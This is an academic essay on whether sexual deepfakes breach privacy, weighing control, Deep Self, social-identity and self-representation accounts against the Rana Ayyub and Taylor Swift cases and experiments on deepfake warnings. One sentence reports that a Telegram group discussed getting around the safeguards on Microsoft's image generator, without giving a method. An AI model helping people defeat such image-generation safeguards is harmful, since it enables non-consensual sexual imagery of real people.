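Véliz (2022), in *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, argues that privacy and control over self-presentation are different things, and her counterexamples help to distinguish the two readings. An employer who makes someone wear formal clothes reduces her control over how she appears but doesn't affect her privacy. This is a good objection to the appearance reading but not to the disclosure reading, because a suit reveals nothing. Véliz also imagines spies who bug your house to catch your cousin. She thinks they take away your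 privacy without interfering with your self-presentation at all. Marmor can answer this on either reading, because the spies hear things you meant only for your cousin, and you appear to them in a way you never chose.

It isn't clear which reading Marmor would choose. Véliz attributes to him the view that people have too much privacy online because they have too much control over their self-presentation there. This view fits the appearance reading best, though someone who hides behind an invented persona also controls what he reveals.

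### The blocked email

Menges offers a counterexample to both readings. You have fallen in love, and you email friends in a distant country because that is the only way you can tell them. Your housemate, just to complicate your life, has hacked the email provider so that every message arrives in a code that no recipient can read. He hasn't read the email himself. He has manipulated your environment without justification, and you can no longer choose whether your friends find out, so on Marmor's definition he has violated your right to privacy. Menges thinks this is wrong, since nobody has learned anything about you.

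The disclosure reading does not help as it stands, because control over what you reveal includes being able to reveal it. Menges considers narrowing the right so that it covers only control over whether information stays concealed, but finds that this fails too. If that control means you decide whether your love stays secret, your housemate takes the decision from you by keeping your love secret against your will.

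A better repair is to adopt the view that Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) defend in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*. They call it Negative Control, and on this view the control that matters is, roughly, the ability to keep others from getting information about you. The housemate has not interfered with that ability. The motel cameras destroyed it, and so would the government that listens to every call, at least for anyone who keeps using the phone. Marmor could adopt this view and keep both of his main cases, but he would have to give up the appearance reading, because someone who publishes a fake does not get any information the woman was keeping from him.

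Menges would replace the idea of choice altogether. On his Deep Self View, others have a pro tanto duty to you not to make personal information about you flow unless that flow expresses your deep self and does not conflict with it. Information flows when it passes from one party to another. Your *deep self* is the set of things you want for their own sake and have wanted stably over time, such as your children's happiness. A flow expresses your deep self when one of those desires helps to bring it about in the right way. This requires no power of reflection, so small children can have a right to privacy. Theories that tie the right to a person's considered judgments about her own desires have trouble accounting for this.

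Because the flow must express the deep self, the men at the motel infringed a guest's right even if she had no desire that conflicted with strangers watching her. Nothing she cared about led to the stream. Menges makes the same point about colleagues who listen at a keyhole while someone tells his partner about his hard childhood. They infringe his right even if he wouldn't have minded their knowing. The housemate infringes no right, because he blocks a flow of information instead of causing one.

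However, if a fake contains no information about the woman that could flow, the Deep Self View is no better able than Negative Control to cover it. Giving up on control does not obviously help either. Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, thinks control is only one strategy for drawing the boundaries that privacy requires, but the boundaries he has in mind concern what other people should know about us.

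Marmor could also reply by using his own distinction between privacy and autonomy. He could say that the housemate interferes with your freedom to run your life, as Connecticut did with its ban on contraceptives, and that not every interference with how you present yourself is a matter of privacy. But he then needs to say which interferences are. The obvious answer is that privacy is breached only when someone finds something out about the person, as the people watching the motel streams did and the housemate did not. By that test, a sexual deepfake does not breach privacy either, unless it is enough that viewers think they have found something out.

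## A fake passed off as real: the video of Rana Ayyub

In April 2018 Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist from Mumbai and a vocal critic of Narendra Modi's government, appeared on the BBC and Al Jazeera to talk about the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl. She condemned religious leaders who had sided with the accused. Within days, a fake quotation and a fake pornographic video were circulating. Twitter users shared the sentence "minor child rapists are also human" as if she had said it, according to The Coalition For Women In Journalism's *India* (2020). The video showed her face on another woman's body.

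Ayyub told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2018) that she received three-minute videos through Facebook and Twitter on 23 April. A man also sent her the video on WhatsApp, after warning her that it would be very disturbing and asking her not to react. She told The World (2019), a US radio programme, that she froze and could not watch beyond three or four frames. She said it felt like "there I was, out there in public domain naked".

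Strangers then wrote to tell Ayyub to give up journalism for prostitution. Others called for her to be gang-raped if she did not stop talking about Hindus and Modi, and people posted her address and phone number. Danielle Citron, a law professor, later described the case to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Stanford CIS's *Tackling the ‘Deep Fake,’ House Grasps for Solution to Doctored Videos* reports that Citron said messages giving Ayyub's address had suggested she was available for sex, and that Ayyub went offline for several months and could not work.

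In *I Was The Victim Of A Deepfake Porn Plot Intended To Silence Me*, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Ayyub wrote that the stress had put her in hospital with palpitations and that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. She still spoke publicly about the campaign, at a conference of editors in Lisbon about five weeks after the video, The Quint reported. She had reason to take the threats seriously, because her colleague Gauri Lankesh had been killed a month after publishing Ayyub's book in a regional language.

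Ayyub complained to the police in New Delhi and named 18 Twitter accounts. Five UN special rapporteurs, independent experts on human rights, wrote to the Indian government that May. In July 2020 the Delhi Police told her that they had been unable to identify the culprits, and HuffPost India reported that the police had decided to stop looking. Fourteen of the 18 accounts were still active and 12 of the offensive messages were still online.

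In Bollea's case, it was hard to say whose relationships with him the publication affected, because he would never deal with most of the people who watched the tape. In Ayyub's case, strangers had her address, and some had read messages that offered her for sex, so what they thought of her mattered a great deal even though she had never met them.

Most targets are less well known than Ayyub. Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist media critic and herself a target, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that a deepfake can damage the job prospects and relationships of people with no public profile. The best recent numbers are from the RMIT survey, which found about 500 victims, most of whom reported some effect on their lives. But that finding combines effects on health, relationships and work, and it includes people who had only received threats, so it does not show how many lost a job or a friend because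 somebody believed a fake was real.

### What the video disclosed

Step 3 of the control argument is hard to defend here, because the video contained no facts about Ayyub's body or sex life. On the strict reading of "learn", viewers could have learned something only about the woman whose body it showed, and even that depends on whether she had agreed to the release of the original film. Story and Jenkins point out in a footnote that anyone who recognised the body of a performer in this position would attribute the acts to the right person, so her complaint would be that someone had exploited her work.

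Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, turns this into a general objection. Suppose someone makes a sexual deepfake from an ordinary photograph that was already public. Using the photograph does not breach the woman's privacy, because it has no sexual content. The finished image has sexual content and looks just like a breach of privacy, but nobody has intruded on anything she actually did. Benn concludes that the breach is "merely simulated". She accepts that the image might feel like a violation, and she thinks it is one because making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent.

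Kirkpatrick makes a similar point about American law, which recognises publicising embarrassing private facts about a person as one type of privacy wrong. A fake that shows something that never happened does not represent a fact, so it is hard to see how publicising it could be a wrong of this type.

Benn's argument is hard to fault if breaching someone's privacy requires gaining access to something real that she had kept to herself. Defenders of the control account can reject that premise, but they need a reason, and the obvious one comes from what privacy is supposed to do for us.

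### False beliefs change relationships too

Suppose one of Ayyub's editors believes the video, starts to find her embarrassing to deal with, and gives the next big story to somebody else. He would have done the same if the video had been a leaked recording of her, because he cannot tell the difference. If privacy matters for the reason Rachels gave, a fake that people believe does the same kind of damage as a leak.

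Denying the fake may not undo the damage. Story and Jenkins cite research going back to the 1950s on how people cling to beliefs after seeing evidence against them. They found no study that tested this for visual memories, but they presume it holds for those too. Véliz has pointed out that a false rumour also puts pressure on people to reveal more than they otherwise would, as when someone answers gossip about her sex life by explaining that she is celibate. Similarly, a woman who wants to prove that a naked body isn't hers may have to describe her own. This would be a loss of privacy even on the strict reading, but it happens only if she decides to answer.

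Lawyers have also argued that the harm is the same. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) cites the American lawyer Melville Nimmer, who wrote in 1968 that a person suffers identically whether the nude picture is real or fake. It also cites a survey by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, whose respondents thought sexual fakes as harmful as real images and slightly more blameworthy. But respondents to the ten-country survey thought that sharing real images deserved criminal punishment significantly more than sharing fakes did. Both surveys record what onlookers think of the conduct, not what happens to the targets' friendships or careers. The example of the editor supports the claim better than either survey, since it depends only on the fact that people act on their beliefs.

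However, two acts can do equal damage and still be different wrongs. Stealing a thousand pounds from someone and selling them a nonexistent car for the same amount cause the same loss, but the first is theft and the second is fraud. Similarly, the editor's behaviour shows that our reason for caring about privacy is also a reason to object to believable fakes, but it does not yet show that the fakes breach privacy.

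### Must the information be true?

Some philosophers think that privacy by definition concerns only truths. Martijn Blaauw, for example, holds that a man who wrongly believes his father is a convicted murderer has no privacy to lose about this, because there is no such fact to keep private.

Blaauw's view has odd results. Suppose your employer opens a letter to you from a hospital and reads that you have a serious illness, but the laboratory mixed up the samples and you are well. Most people would say that he breached your privacy as soon as he read the letter. On Blaauw's view he only tried to, at least as far as the illness is concerned. Similarly, a hacker who read a thousand patients' diagnoses would breach the privacy only of those whose diagnoses were correct.

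Defenders of Blaauw's view can reply that the employer did learn some truths, such as that you had been tested and what the letter told you. Attempted breaches can also be seriously wrong. Klemens Kappel prefers to say that a person can violate your right to privacy without reducing your privacy. His example is a burglar with poor German who reads a neighbour's letter and concludes that the neighbour belongs to a neo-Nazi party, when the party has turned him down.

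These examples help less with Ayyub's case than they seem to. In each one somebody opens a letter or breaks into a house or a database, but nobody opened or broke into anything of Ayyub's. Whoever made the video knew it was fake, so he wasn't trying to find out or expose anything true. Someone who forwarded it believing it was real was trying to expose her. If the only way to connect the video to privacy is through attempts, then the man who was fooled comes closer to breaching her privacy than the man who made it. That can't be the right account of what the campaign did to her.

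Lundgren (2025), in *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?*, considers whether spreading false information can violate a moral right to privacy, an issue he describes as often ignored but highly contentious. Answers normally depend on how one conceives of the right, but Lundgren argues from premises that any conception of it must accept. This method is attractive because it would not require anyone to first settle whether Marmor's right protects what we reveal or how we appear. It is also demanding, because the premises have to be acceptable to people like Blaauw as well. Even a neutral-sounding premise such as "a breach of privacy must concern something a person is entitled to keep to herself" would be open to dispute. Blaauw would say that nobody can keep a falsehood to herself, and his opponents would say that she can keep the whole subject to herself.

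### Private subjects and the English rule

Keren-Paz, who teaches private law at the University of Sheffield, defends the view that privacy covers a whole subject, including false information about it. He compares information to genes. A gene can have several versions, called alleles, and if the gene is private, so is every allele. If the size of a man's penis is private, then any statement of its size is about something private, even if the figure is wrong. A person's naked body is also private, and a fake nude is one allele of it, whether the fake body is prettier or uglier than the real one.

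He thinks English law largely takes this view already. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Canadian folk singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend, Niema Ash, who had written a book about her. The Court of Appeal held that a claim for misuse of private information depends on whether the information is private, not on whether it is true. It added that if the real complaint is about damage to reputation, a court may throw out the privacy claim as an abuse of process, since otherwise people could use privacy law to get around the rules on defamation.

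Some privacy scholars doubt that the case settles much about wholly invented material, because the book contained both true and false statements. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving ‘Souls’?*, is more confident and argues that the English tort already covers false written statements, so it should logically extend to false pictures and recordings, though the courts would first have to decide how strongly the tort protects a person's image as such. Moosavian's reasons for protecting privacy include Rachels's point about relationships.

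A court might have practical reasons to ignore truth that don't apply to morality, but one of Keren-Paz's reasons applies to both. If people had to sue in defamation over false claims and in privacy over true ones, they would first have to tell the court which kind theirs was. He imagines a gay teenager in a conservative religious community whom somebody threatens to out. Making him establish whether the claim is true, possibly in front of his parents, would out him, which is what he went to court to prevent. Similarly, outside court, a friend who asks Ayyub "Is that really you?" is already asking about something that is none of his business.

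The gene comparison also improves on the appearance reading of Marmor, which turned almost any serious lie about a person into a breach of privacy. If the right covers only appearances on private subjects, most of those lies no longer count as breaches. This limit also separates the two fakes in Ayyub's case. The invented quotation was a lie about her but didn't breach her privacy, because a journalist's opinion on the punishment of rapists is not a private subject, especially when she has just discussed the crime on television. The video did breach her privacy, because her naked body is a private subject.

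One worry is that this makes guessing a breach of privacy. Colleagues who bet on whether a co-worker is pregnant are discussing a private subject, and at least some of their guesses are false. They are being rude, but it seems too much to say that every one of them has violated her right to privacy. Keren-Paz writes that privacy spares us a "seemingly informed discussion of private matters". The colleagues are openly guessing, whereas someone who claims to have seen her scan results seems informed, even if he is lying. Sharing a convincing video gives an even stronger impression of knowledge, because people generally treat a recording as better evidence than a story.

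This lets the defender of the control account answer the question left over from the Gawker case, of what the publisher of a fake takes from the woman it shows. He takes away her control over whether people have any picture of her naked at all. After the video, many strangers who had been aware that they were only wondering what Ayyub looked like undressed thought they knew, though she had not decided that they should.

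Benn could still object that "thinking that you know" is exactly what a simulated breach produces. That is true, so the disagreement is partly verbal. But it is also substantive, because the gene comparison predicts which lies people will find invasive and which they will find merely malicious, and the prediction seems correct in Ayyub's case.

### Tampering with a social identity

Story and Jenkins share the control account's starting point, that people need to control their relations with others, but they don't need the word "privacy" at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

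1. People have a strong interest in autonomy over their social relations, that is, in having a say over whom they deal with and on what terms.
2. How others deal with you depends on your social identity, which is who they take you to be.
3. So you have a right that others not tamper with your social identity.
4. Someone who distributes an intentionally non-veridical representation of you without your consent (one that he means not to match what really happened or what you are really like) tampers with it, if the representation is socially significant.
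5. So distributing a sexual deepfake of you without your consent is inherently pro tanto wrong.

Kirkpatrick compares this view with that of Adrienne de Ruiter, who argues that such a deepfake violates a right to digital self-representation. De Ruiter focuses on whether the image goes against the person's will and sense of self, while Story and Jenkins focus on who that person is to the people around them.

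The word "tamper" matters because Story and Jenkins think that tampering implies intent, and they need this implication to answer an objection. A man who makes a fake for himself, or merely fantasises about a colleague, may begin to treat her differently, so he too might seem to interfere with her social relations. Story and Jenkins agree that this is often a reason not to do these things. But he can do either without intending to change her social identity, whereas they think that distributing a fake always involves that intention.

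Ayyub's tormentors clearly intended to change who she was taken to be. This is less clear for a man who posts a fake of his neighbour to a forum of strangers because they enjoy such fakes. He knows that people might recognise her, but he isn't trying to change who they take her to be. Story and Jenkins could say that he intends to misrepresent her and that this is enough, but the intention required would then be fairly minimal. People who forwarded Ayyub's video because they believed it raise a similar difficulty. They did not mean to misrepresent her, so it is doubtful that they tampered with anything, but she surely has a complaint against them. Keren-Paz's view handles their case more easily, because they spread information on a private subject and what they believed about it makes no difference.

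The qualification in step 4 excludes trivial fakes. Story and Jenkins mention a video that puts Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire in a rather dull scene from the 2002 film *Spider-Man*. Carrey did not agree to the video, but it has no social significance, so their principle does not apply.

Satire is harder for the view to handle because a good satirical fake is meant to change what people think of its target. The view can still permit some satire because the wrong is only pro tanto and can be outweighed by the public value of mocking a prime minister. Story and Jenkins also allow that a representation can be veridical in one respect and not in another. A fake of a minister snoring through a meeting about floods might show something true about how he handled the floods, even though he never fell asleep. It is hard to think of anything true about Ayyub's journalism that a pornographic video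 could show.

Story and Jenkins think that whether it is inherently objectionable to distribute such a fake of a dead person depends on how long ago the person died. This fits the idea of social identity quite well. A fake of a woman who died last month could change who she is to her children and the people who used to work for her, whereas nobody alive ever dealt with the emperor Augustus. But the right is supposed to rest on a person's interest in exercising autonomy over her relations, and the dead cannot exercise it, however recently they died. So the right has to outlive the activity it protects, at least for a while. That isn't absurd, since we also think we should keep promises to people who have recently died, but it needs a further argument.

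The right against tampering covers different acts from the right to privacy. Gawker's excerpt showed what really happened, so Gawker did not tamper with Bollea's social identity in this sense, however badly it treated him. The invented quotation did tamper with Ayyub's social identity, although it involved nothing private. On this view, the publishers of the Bollea tape and the Ayyub video committed different wrongs against the same interest, much as a thief and a fraudster do.

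This result neatly covers both of the fakes that Ayyub complained about, but it misses the difference between them. If her enemies had instead faked a film of her taking a bribe, that would have tampered with her social identity at least as much, and it might have done more damage to her career as a journalist. But she would hardly have said that she felt naked in public. She described feeling exposed as soon as she saw the first frames, before she could have known how anyone else would react. Unlike the claim that the video misrepresented her, the claim that it breached her privacy is at least an attempt to explain that feeling.

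### Whether the wrong is just defamation

If the complaint about the video is that people believed something false about Ayyub and treated her worse for it, defamation seems to cover it already. This seriously challenges the control account, because the fake would then wrong her for the same reason that the invented quotation does. Lawyers often rely on defamation in such cases. In 2024 the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 from a father and son over sexual deepfakes of her, and Keren-Paz reports that the claim was for defamation.

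We can test the challenge by considering a fake that does not discredit its subject, such as one that shows a married woman in bed with her husband, doing nothing her society disapproves of. Even if viewers believe it and think no worse of her, she would still have a strong objection to its publication. Benn uses this sort of case to show that the risk of stigma cannot be the whole problem, and Story and Jenkins likewise deny that defamation is always what makes sexual deepfakes objectionable.

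Even if people will laugh at the couple anyway, and ridicule is enough for defamation, Benn argues that ridicule can't be the basis of the objection to these images, because the objection would remain if people stopped laughing. Stretching "defamation" to cover any false belief about a person that she would rather others did not have would only give Story and Jenkins's right a different name.

Defamation law has a problem even when people do think less of the target. In English law a statement is defamatory if it would lower someone in the eyes of right-thinking people. A judge hearing Ayyub's case would have to say either that right-thinking people look down on a woman for having sex or that the video did not defame her. Keren-Paz thinks courts should avoid endorsing the prejudice by treating the case as a privacy claim, under which they could still award damages for any harm to her reputation.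 He adds that in Britain and the EU, privacy claimants can more easily get a quick injunction and have longer to sue than defamation claimants.

The control account does better with the married couple, who are much like Rachels's couple with nothing to hide. If their colleagues believe the fake, they will think they have seen something the couple chose to share with no one, and the couple will have to work with them. This is a much smaller change than the one Ayyub went through, and if only strangers in another country saw the fake, the couple's relationships might not change at all. The explanation from relationships would then be weak, though the colleagues' case is enough to show that it is not just the defamation explanation in other words.

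Truth also matters differently here than in defamation, where a publisher can defend himself by showing that what he published is true. If the publisher of this fake answered the couple's complaint by pointing out that they are married and do sleep together, the answer would be ridiculous. This suggests that their main objection was not that he misrepresented their marriage.

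## A fake known to be fake: the images of Taylor Swift

In late January 2024, users of the message board 4chan and of X spread AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift. One post on X drew more than 47 million views before the company removed it. Graphika, a firm that researches disinformation, traced the images to a 4chan community. Members of a Telegram group had also been discussing how to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's image generator, which Microsoft later changed.

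X said it would suspend accounts that helped spread the images, but people kept reposting them and copies reached other platforms. X blocked searches for Swift's name on 27 January and lifted the block two days later. Meanwhile, her fans flooded the relevant hashtags with clips of her performances. Within days, four US senators introduced a bill that would let victims sue over such "digital forgeries".

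Few viewers can have believed that the images showed real events. Some were deliberately absurd (one included a character from *Sesame Street*), and news reports described them as AI-generated. A person close to Swift told the Daily Mail that they were "abusive, offensive, exploitative", and most public comment agreed. Yet nobody seems to have learned or come to believe anything about Swift from them. Ayyub's video could at least be described as giving viewers false beliefs about a private subject. If the Swift images cannot be described that way, step 3 of the control argument looks false here even on the loose reading of "learn".

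### Wells's argument

In 2026 the philosopher Thomas Wells drew the conclusion that this seems to invite. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Everyone knows that sexual images of this kind are almost surely fake.
2. Privacy concerns what other people know about us, or think they know.
3. People who see an image they know to be almost surely fake do not come to know anything about the person shown, or to think that they do.
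4. So the person shown has no reasonable complaint about her privacy.

Under this argument, Ayyub can still complain about a loss of privacy, because people who believed the video thought they knew something about her. Swift can also complain, but about something other than privacy, such as the lack of consent that is central to Mahr's account.

### Does everyone know?

Premise 1 is close to true of Swift. Even so, if one view in a hundred had come from someone who took the images for real, that would make 470,000 views. (A view is not a person, and the real share may have been much smaller.)

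The premise that viewers know an image is fake is much less plausible when the person shown isn't famous. Suppose a man receives a nude picture of a woman in his company's accounts department. He would be foolish to feel nearly certain that it's fake, because former partners do leak real pictures. He can infer little about this picture from the fact that most sexual images of pop stars are fake.

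A sexual deepfake may still harm a woman when viewers are almost sure it is fake. A head teacher who is 95 per cent sure that a picture of a job applicant is fake might still choose another applicant who is about as good, even though he would truthfully say he doesn't believe the picture.

Premises 1 and 2 together also have an awkward consequence. If everyone assumed that sexual images online were fake, they would assume it of real ones too. Viewers would have dismissed the Bollea tape as another fake if Gawker had posted it in such a world, so none of them would have known anything about him from it or thought that they did. Premise 2 would imply that he had no complaint, although millions of people had watched him in bed.

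Wells could amend premise 2 so that privacy also concerns what others actually see of us, whatever they believe about it. Bollea would then have a privacy complaint again, but Swift still wouldn't, because nobody saw her body. The change is sensible, but it means that a breach of privacy doesn't always depend on what viewers believe.

### Doubting what you can see

Story and Jenkins reply to this sort of argument by appealing to what they call *phenomenal immediacy*, which is how hard a representation is to doubt while one is looking at it. A realistic video of Swift has much more of it than a written story about her. They imagine a future fake with even more, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, which surrounds people with lifelike simulations. They think that, other things being equal, the more immediate a fake is, the more seriously its publisher wrongs the person it shows.

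Story and Jenkins refer to the philosopher Tamar Gendler's idea of an *alief*, an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone who steps onto a glass walkway over a canyon may believe it is perfectly safe and still tremble. Similarly, a man who watches a fake of a female colleague may know that it isn't her and still feel, the next time they meet, as if he had seen her undressed. Story and Jenkins add that an experience can go on shaping how we treat someone after we have forgotten it. They also make the point that came up in Ayyub's case, that people cling to discredited beliefs.

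If viewers slide back into believing the fake, step 3 of Wells's argument is false. An alief doesn't make it false, because the person on the walkway doesn't think that she is about to fall, and the colleague doesn't think that he knows what the woman looks like. But an alief can change how he behaves towards her. Anyone who values privacy for Rachels's reason should care about that change, so it is a reason to doubt premise 2, which counts only what people know or think they know.

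### Experiments on labels and warnings

Early evidence about labels comes from *Deepfake Privacy*, in which Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos, some labelled as fictional. Labels made non-sexual deepfakes seem substantially less wrong to respondents, but did not make sexual ones seem any less wrong. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for making sexual deepfakes without consent.

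If deceiving viewers were the only wrong, a label should have helped in both cases. But respondents may have assumed that labels would soon be cropped off, or reacted to the sexual content without considering who would believe it. In any case, the survey measured what people condemned, so Wells could still say they were right to condemn the videos but wrong to call the problem privacy.

Psychologists have since tested whether a deepfake still influences viewers who have been warned that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, with 175 Americans, 75 read a warning that a video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", then watched it. In the video, a fictional official called John Carter seemed to admit taking a bribe. The other 100 watched a version in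 which background noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say.

The warned group gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the group that heard no confession. Of the 75 people who read the warning, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still gave its content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. The warned group also thought him less suitable for public office.

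The second experiment had 275 participants and included a group who saw the deepfake without any warning. That group averaged 2.14, compared with 0.62 for people who read the specific warning and −0.29 for those who heard no confession, so the specific warning removed just over 60 per cent of the effect. In the third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Half of the 30 warned viewers who thought the video was fake still relied on it.

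There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the group who "thought the video was fake" seems to include people who answered only "maybe", which is well short of the near-certainty that Wells has in mind. Second, Carter exists only in the experiment, and participants know almost nothing about him except that he confessed on video. They might reasonably call him guilty as they would a character in a film, without believing that any crime took place. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though they found no sign of it in participants' written answers.

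A larger follow-up by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found similar results in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they remained higher than among people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover saying that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and voiceover cut the video's effect by only about half.

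This somewhat surprised Spearing and colleagues, because corrections often do remove false impressions of people. They suggest that the accusation filled a gap in participants' picture of an event. Somebody had driven the car, and once the warning discredited the witness, participants had no other suspect. If that is the explanation, it supports Wells in Swift's case. Nobody was trying to work out what Swift had done on a particular evening, so the images filled no such gap, and viewers who knew they were fake had no reason to rely on them.

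In a preregistered survey experiment, 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed that contained explicit, private or ordinary images of an invented politician. Those who saw explicit AI-generated images rated the politician as less trustworthy and less competent, and were less willing to vote for the candidate. Unexpectedly, the drop was larger for male politicians. Because the experiment compared kinds of image, it doesn't by itself show how much it helps to know that an image is fake. Petrova (2026) comes closer to that question in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, which reports on a study where support for politicians fell even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks did not repair all of the damage.

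The findings in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) are more favourable to Wells. The researchers gave 443 people misinformation about political scandals as homemade deepfakes, audio or plain text. The deepfakes created false memories and in some cases cut reported voting intentions by up to 20 per cent. But they were not consistently more effective than the text, which is hard to reconcile with the importance that Story and Jenkins attach to phenomenal immediacy. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after they explained the deception. An experimenter's explanation is more thorough than a label under a post, but people who followed the Swift story in the news got a fairly similar explanation.

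On balance, a warning reduces a fake's influence but does not reliably remove it, and how much remains probably depends on whether the fake answers a question people were already asking. These studies did not measure how acquaintances treat a woman after seeing a sexual fake of her. The participants rated politicians and invented characters, whom they would not have to work with afterwards. A manager could rate a woman as competent as before and still stop sending her to meet clients, or fall silent when she comes into the room. The control account is about this sort of change. It would be difficult to study experimentally, since researchers could hardly circulate sexual fakes of real people in their workplaces.

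### A private subject without a belief

Keren-Paz disputes premise 2. He uses the term "known fakes" for intimate images that a reasonable viewer would recognise as fake, and argues, "somewhat provisionally", that publishing them can breach privacy too.

Keren-Paz's main example is an Israeli concert leaflet from 2015 that showed Ayelet Shaked, then a right-wing member of parliament, partly undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. Nobody could have mistaken it for a record of a real event. He thinks the armband was a fair, if vile, comment on her politics, but the undressing was unfair because it had no connection with anything she had said or done, and because people use this kind of ridicule mostly against women.

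The contrast convincingly shows that the leaflet was unfair and discriminatory, but it takes a further argument to show that the leaflet breached her privacy. For this, Keren-Paz relies on his comparison with genes. But that view had to be limited to discussion that *seems informed*, because otherwise colleagues who openly guess about a pregnancy would all be violating a right. A known fake doesn't seem informed, so the view covers known fakes only if its defenders drop the limit, and then the guessing colleagues would be violating a right too.

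Keren-Paz acknowledges the difficulty and says he is "not certain" of his conclusion. He also tries treating a known fake as a kind of opinion. In defamation law an opinion can be defamatory if it rests on defamatory claims, so by analogy an opinion that rests on private facts should count as a misuse of them. But someone who offers a defamatory opinion normally asserts or implies the claims it rests on, and the people who posted the Swift images asserted nothing about her body. The analogy works only if a picture that nobody puts forward as true already counts as a private fact, which Wells denies.

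Some psychological work that Keren-Paz cites offers better support. Daniel Wegner and his colleagues found that the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as the sentence saying that she did. Linking a person with something can affect what people think of her, even when the link is a denial. This is evidence that a known fake can do harm, but the harm is to reputation, and a denial about a slap has nothing to do with privacy.

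He also mentions Ayyub, who could tell at once that the body in the video wasn't hers and still ended up in hospital. Her case is weak evidence about known fakes, because a fake counts as known when its viewers recognise it as fake, and many who saw the video may not have.

### Being portrayed as one would refuse to be

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that the most distinctive wrong is using digital data about a person's face or voice to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. This wrong doesn't depend on what viewers believe. De Ruiter does not think every deepfake is wrong. It depends on whether the person shown would object, whether the deepfake deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. These factors are separate, so a label can prevent the deception while the person still objects to the portrayal.

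De Ruiter argues that the maker violates a right to *digital self-representation*. This right forbids others to manipulate data that represent a person's face or voice in "hyper-realistic footage" that shows her in ways to which she would object. It does not let people decide everything about how others represent them online, so newspapers and critics can still publish unflattering photographs and reviews.

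The argument for the right has two parts. The first comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an unwilling woman uses her for his purposes and ignores her will. But this doesn't explain why using her face is so bad, since there are many ways to ignore a person's will. To explain that, de Ruiter draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people do not have bodies but *are* bodies. Other people recognise us by our faces and voices, and we recognise ourselves by them too. Surgeons and ethicists debating face transplants have made the same point. So the target of a realistic fake can't easily dismiss it as a picture of somebody else.

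De Ruiter supports this by quoting women whose faces appeared in such videos. One said it felt "weird and gross" to see her face "where it shouldn't be". This is good evidence for the account, because she does not mention what anyone else might think. Two others worried that people would believe the video, and Wells's account could explain that worry equally well. The testimony therefore shows that some of the distress doesn't depend on the video being believed, but not how much.

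The account gives the right answer about Swift without a theory of how 47 million views affected anyone's beliefs. It also implies that a sexual deepfake would wrong her even if she were the only person who ever saw it.

De Ruiter's account has trouble with realism, however. Suppose that someone posts a photorealistic fake of Swift, someone else posts an equally explicit drawing of her, and nobody mistakes either for a real event. De Ruiter's right covers the fake but apparently not the drawing. She could reply that people identify much more closely with a realistic image of their own face than with a sketch. That is probably true, but it seems to show that the drawing is less bad, not that it violates no right at all.

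It is also unclear which objections should count. De Ruiter describes a 2018 video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, until the screen splits and shows the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. Peele made it to warn people about deepfakes. If Obama objected, the right as stated would seem to forbid the video, and it would also seem to forbid a realistic clip of a footballer in a rival team's shirt if the footballer objected. A defender of the right must either hold that some objections are weightier than others, as sexual ones surely are, or accept that the right is often outweighed. Both seem possible, but in either case a sexual deepfake is especially serious because it is sexual, and the right to self-representation doesn't explain that.

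### Control without information

Like the control account, de Ruiter's view gives people a say, but over how others portray them rather than what others can find out about them. Someone can violate the right she describes without giving anybody any information, true or false.

De Ruiter does connect the right to other people, since she holds that non-consensual deepfakes interfere with the process through which a person's identity is "socially constituted". When everyone knows the image is fake, this could mean that people start to treat the woman differently even though their beliefs about her haven't changed. That would keep the link with relationships, but it makes the wrong depend on effects the experiments have not measured. It could also mean that the image goes against the woman's own sense of who she is. That would hold whatever other people do, but then her relations with them would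 no longer explain the wrong, and de Ruiter would be closer to Kirkpatrick, for whom authority over one's likeness is an interest separate from any harm.

The link with relationships may still be defensible. Suppose that a woman's colleagues have all seen a sexual fake of her and know that it is fake. At the next meeting, each of them knows that the others have seen it, and so does she. Nobody has a new belief about her body, but she now has to deal with people who have looked at a naked figure with her face, and she had no say in that. A defender of the control account could replace "what others can learn about us" in step 2 with "how others can see us shown". The appearance reading of Marmor would allow this if a person can count as appearing naked to people who know the image is fake.

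But the new wording also covers acts that few people would call breaches of privacy. If someone sent a crude cartoon of the woman or an obscene story about her round the department, it could spoil the meeting just as thoroughly. The sender would certainly have wronged her, but most people would call it harassment. Once the argument no longer requires viewers to believe anything, it explains the wrong in the office but gives little reason to call it a wrong of privacy.

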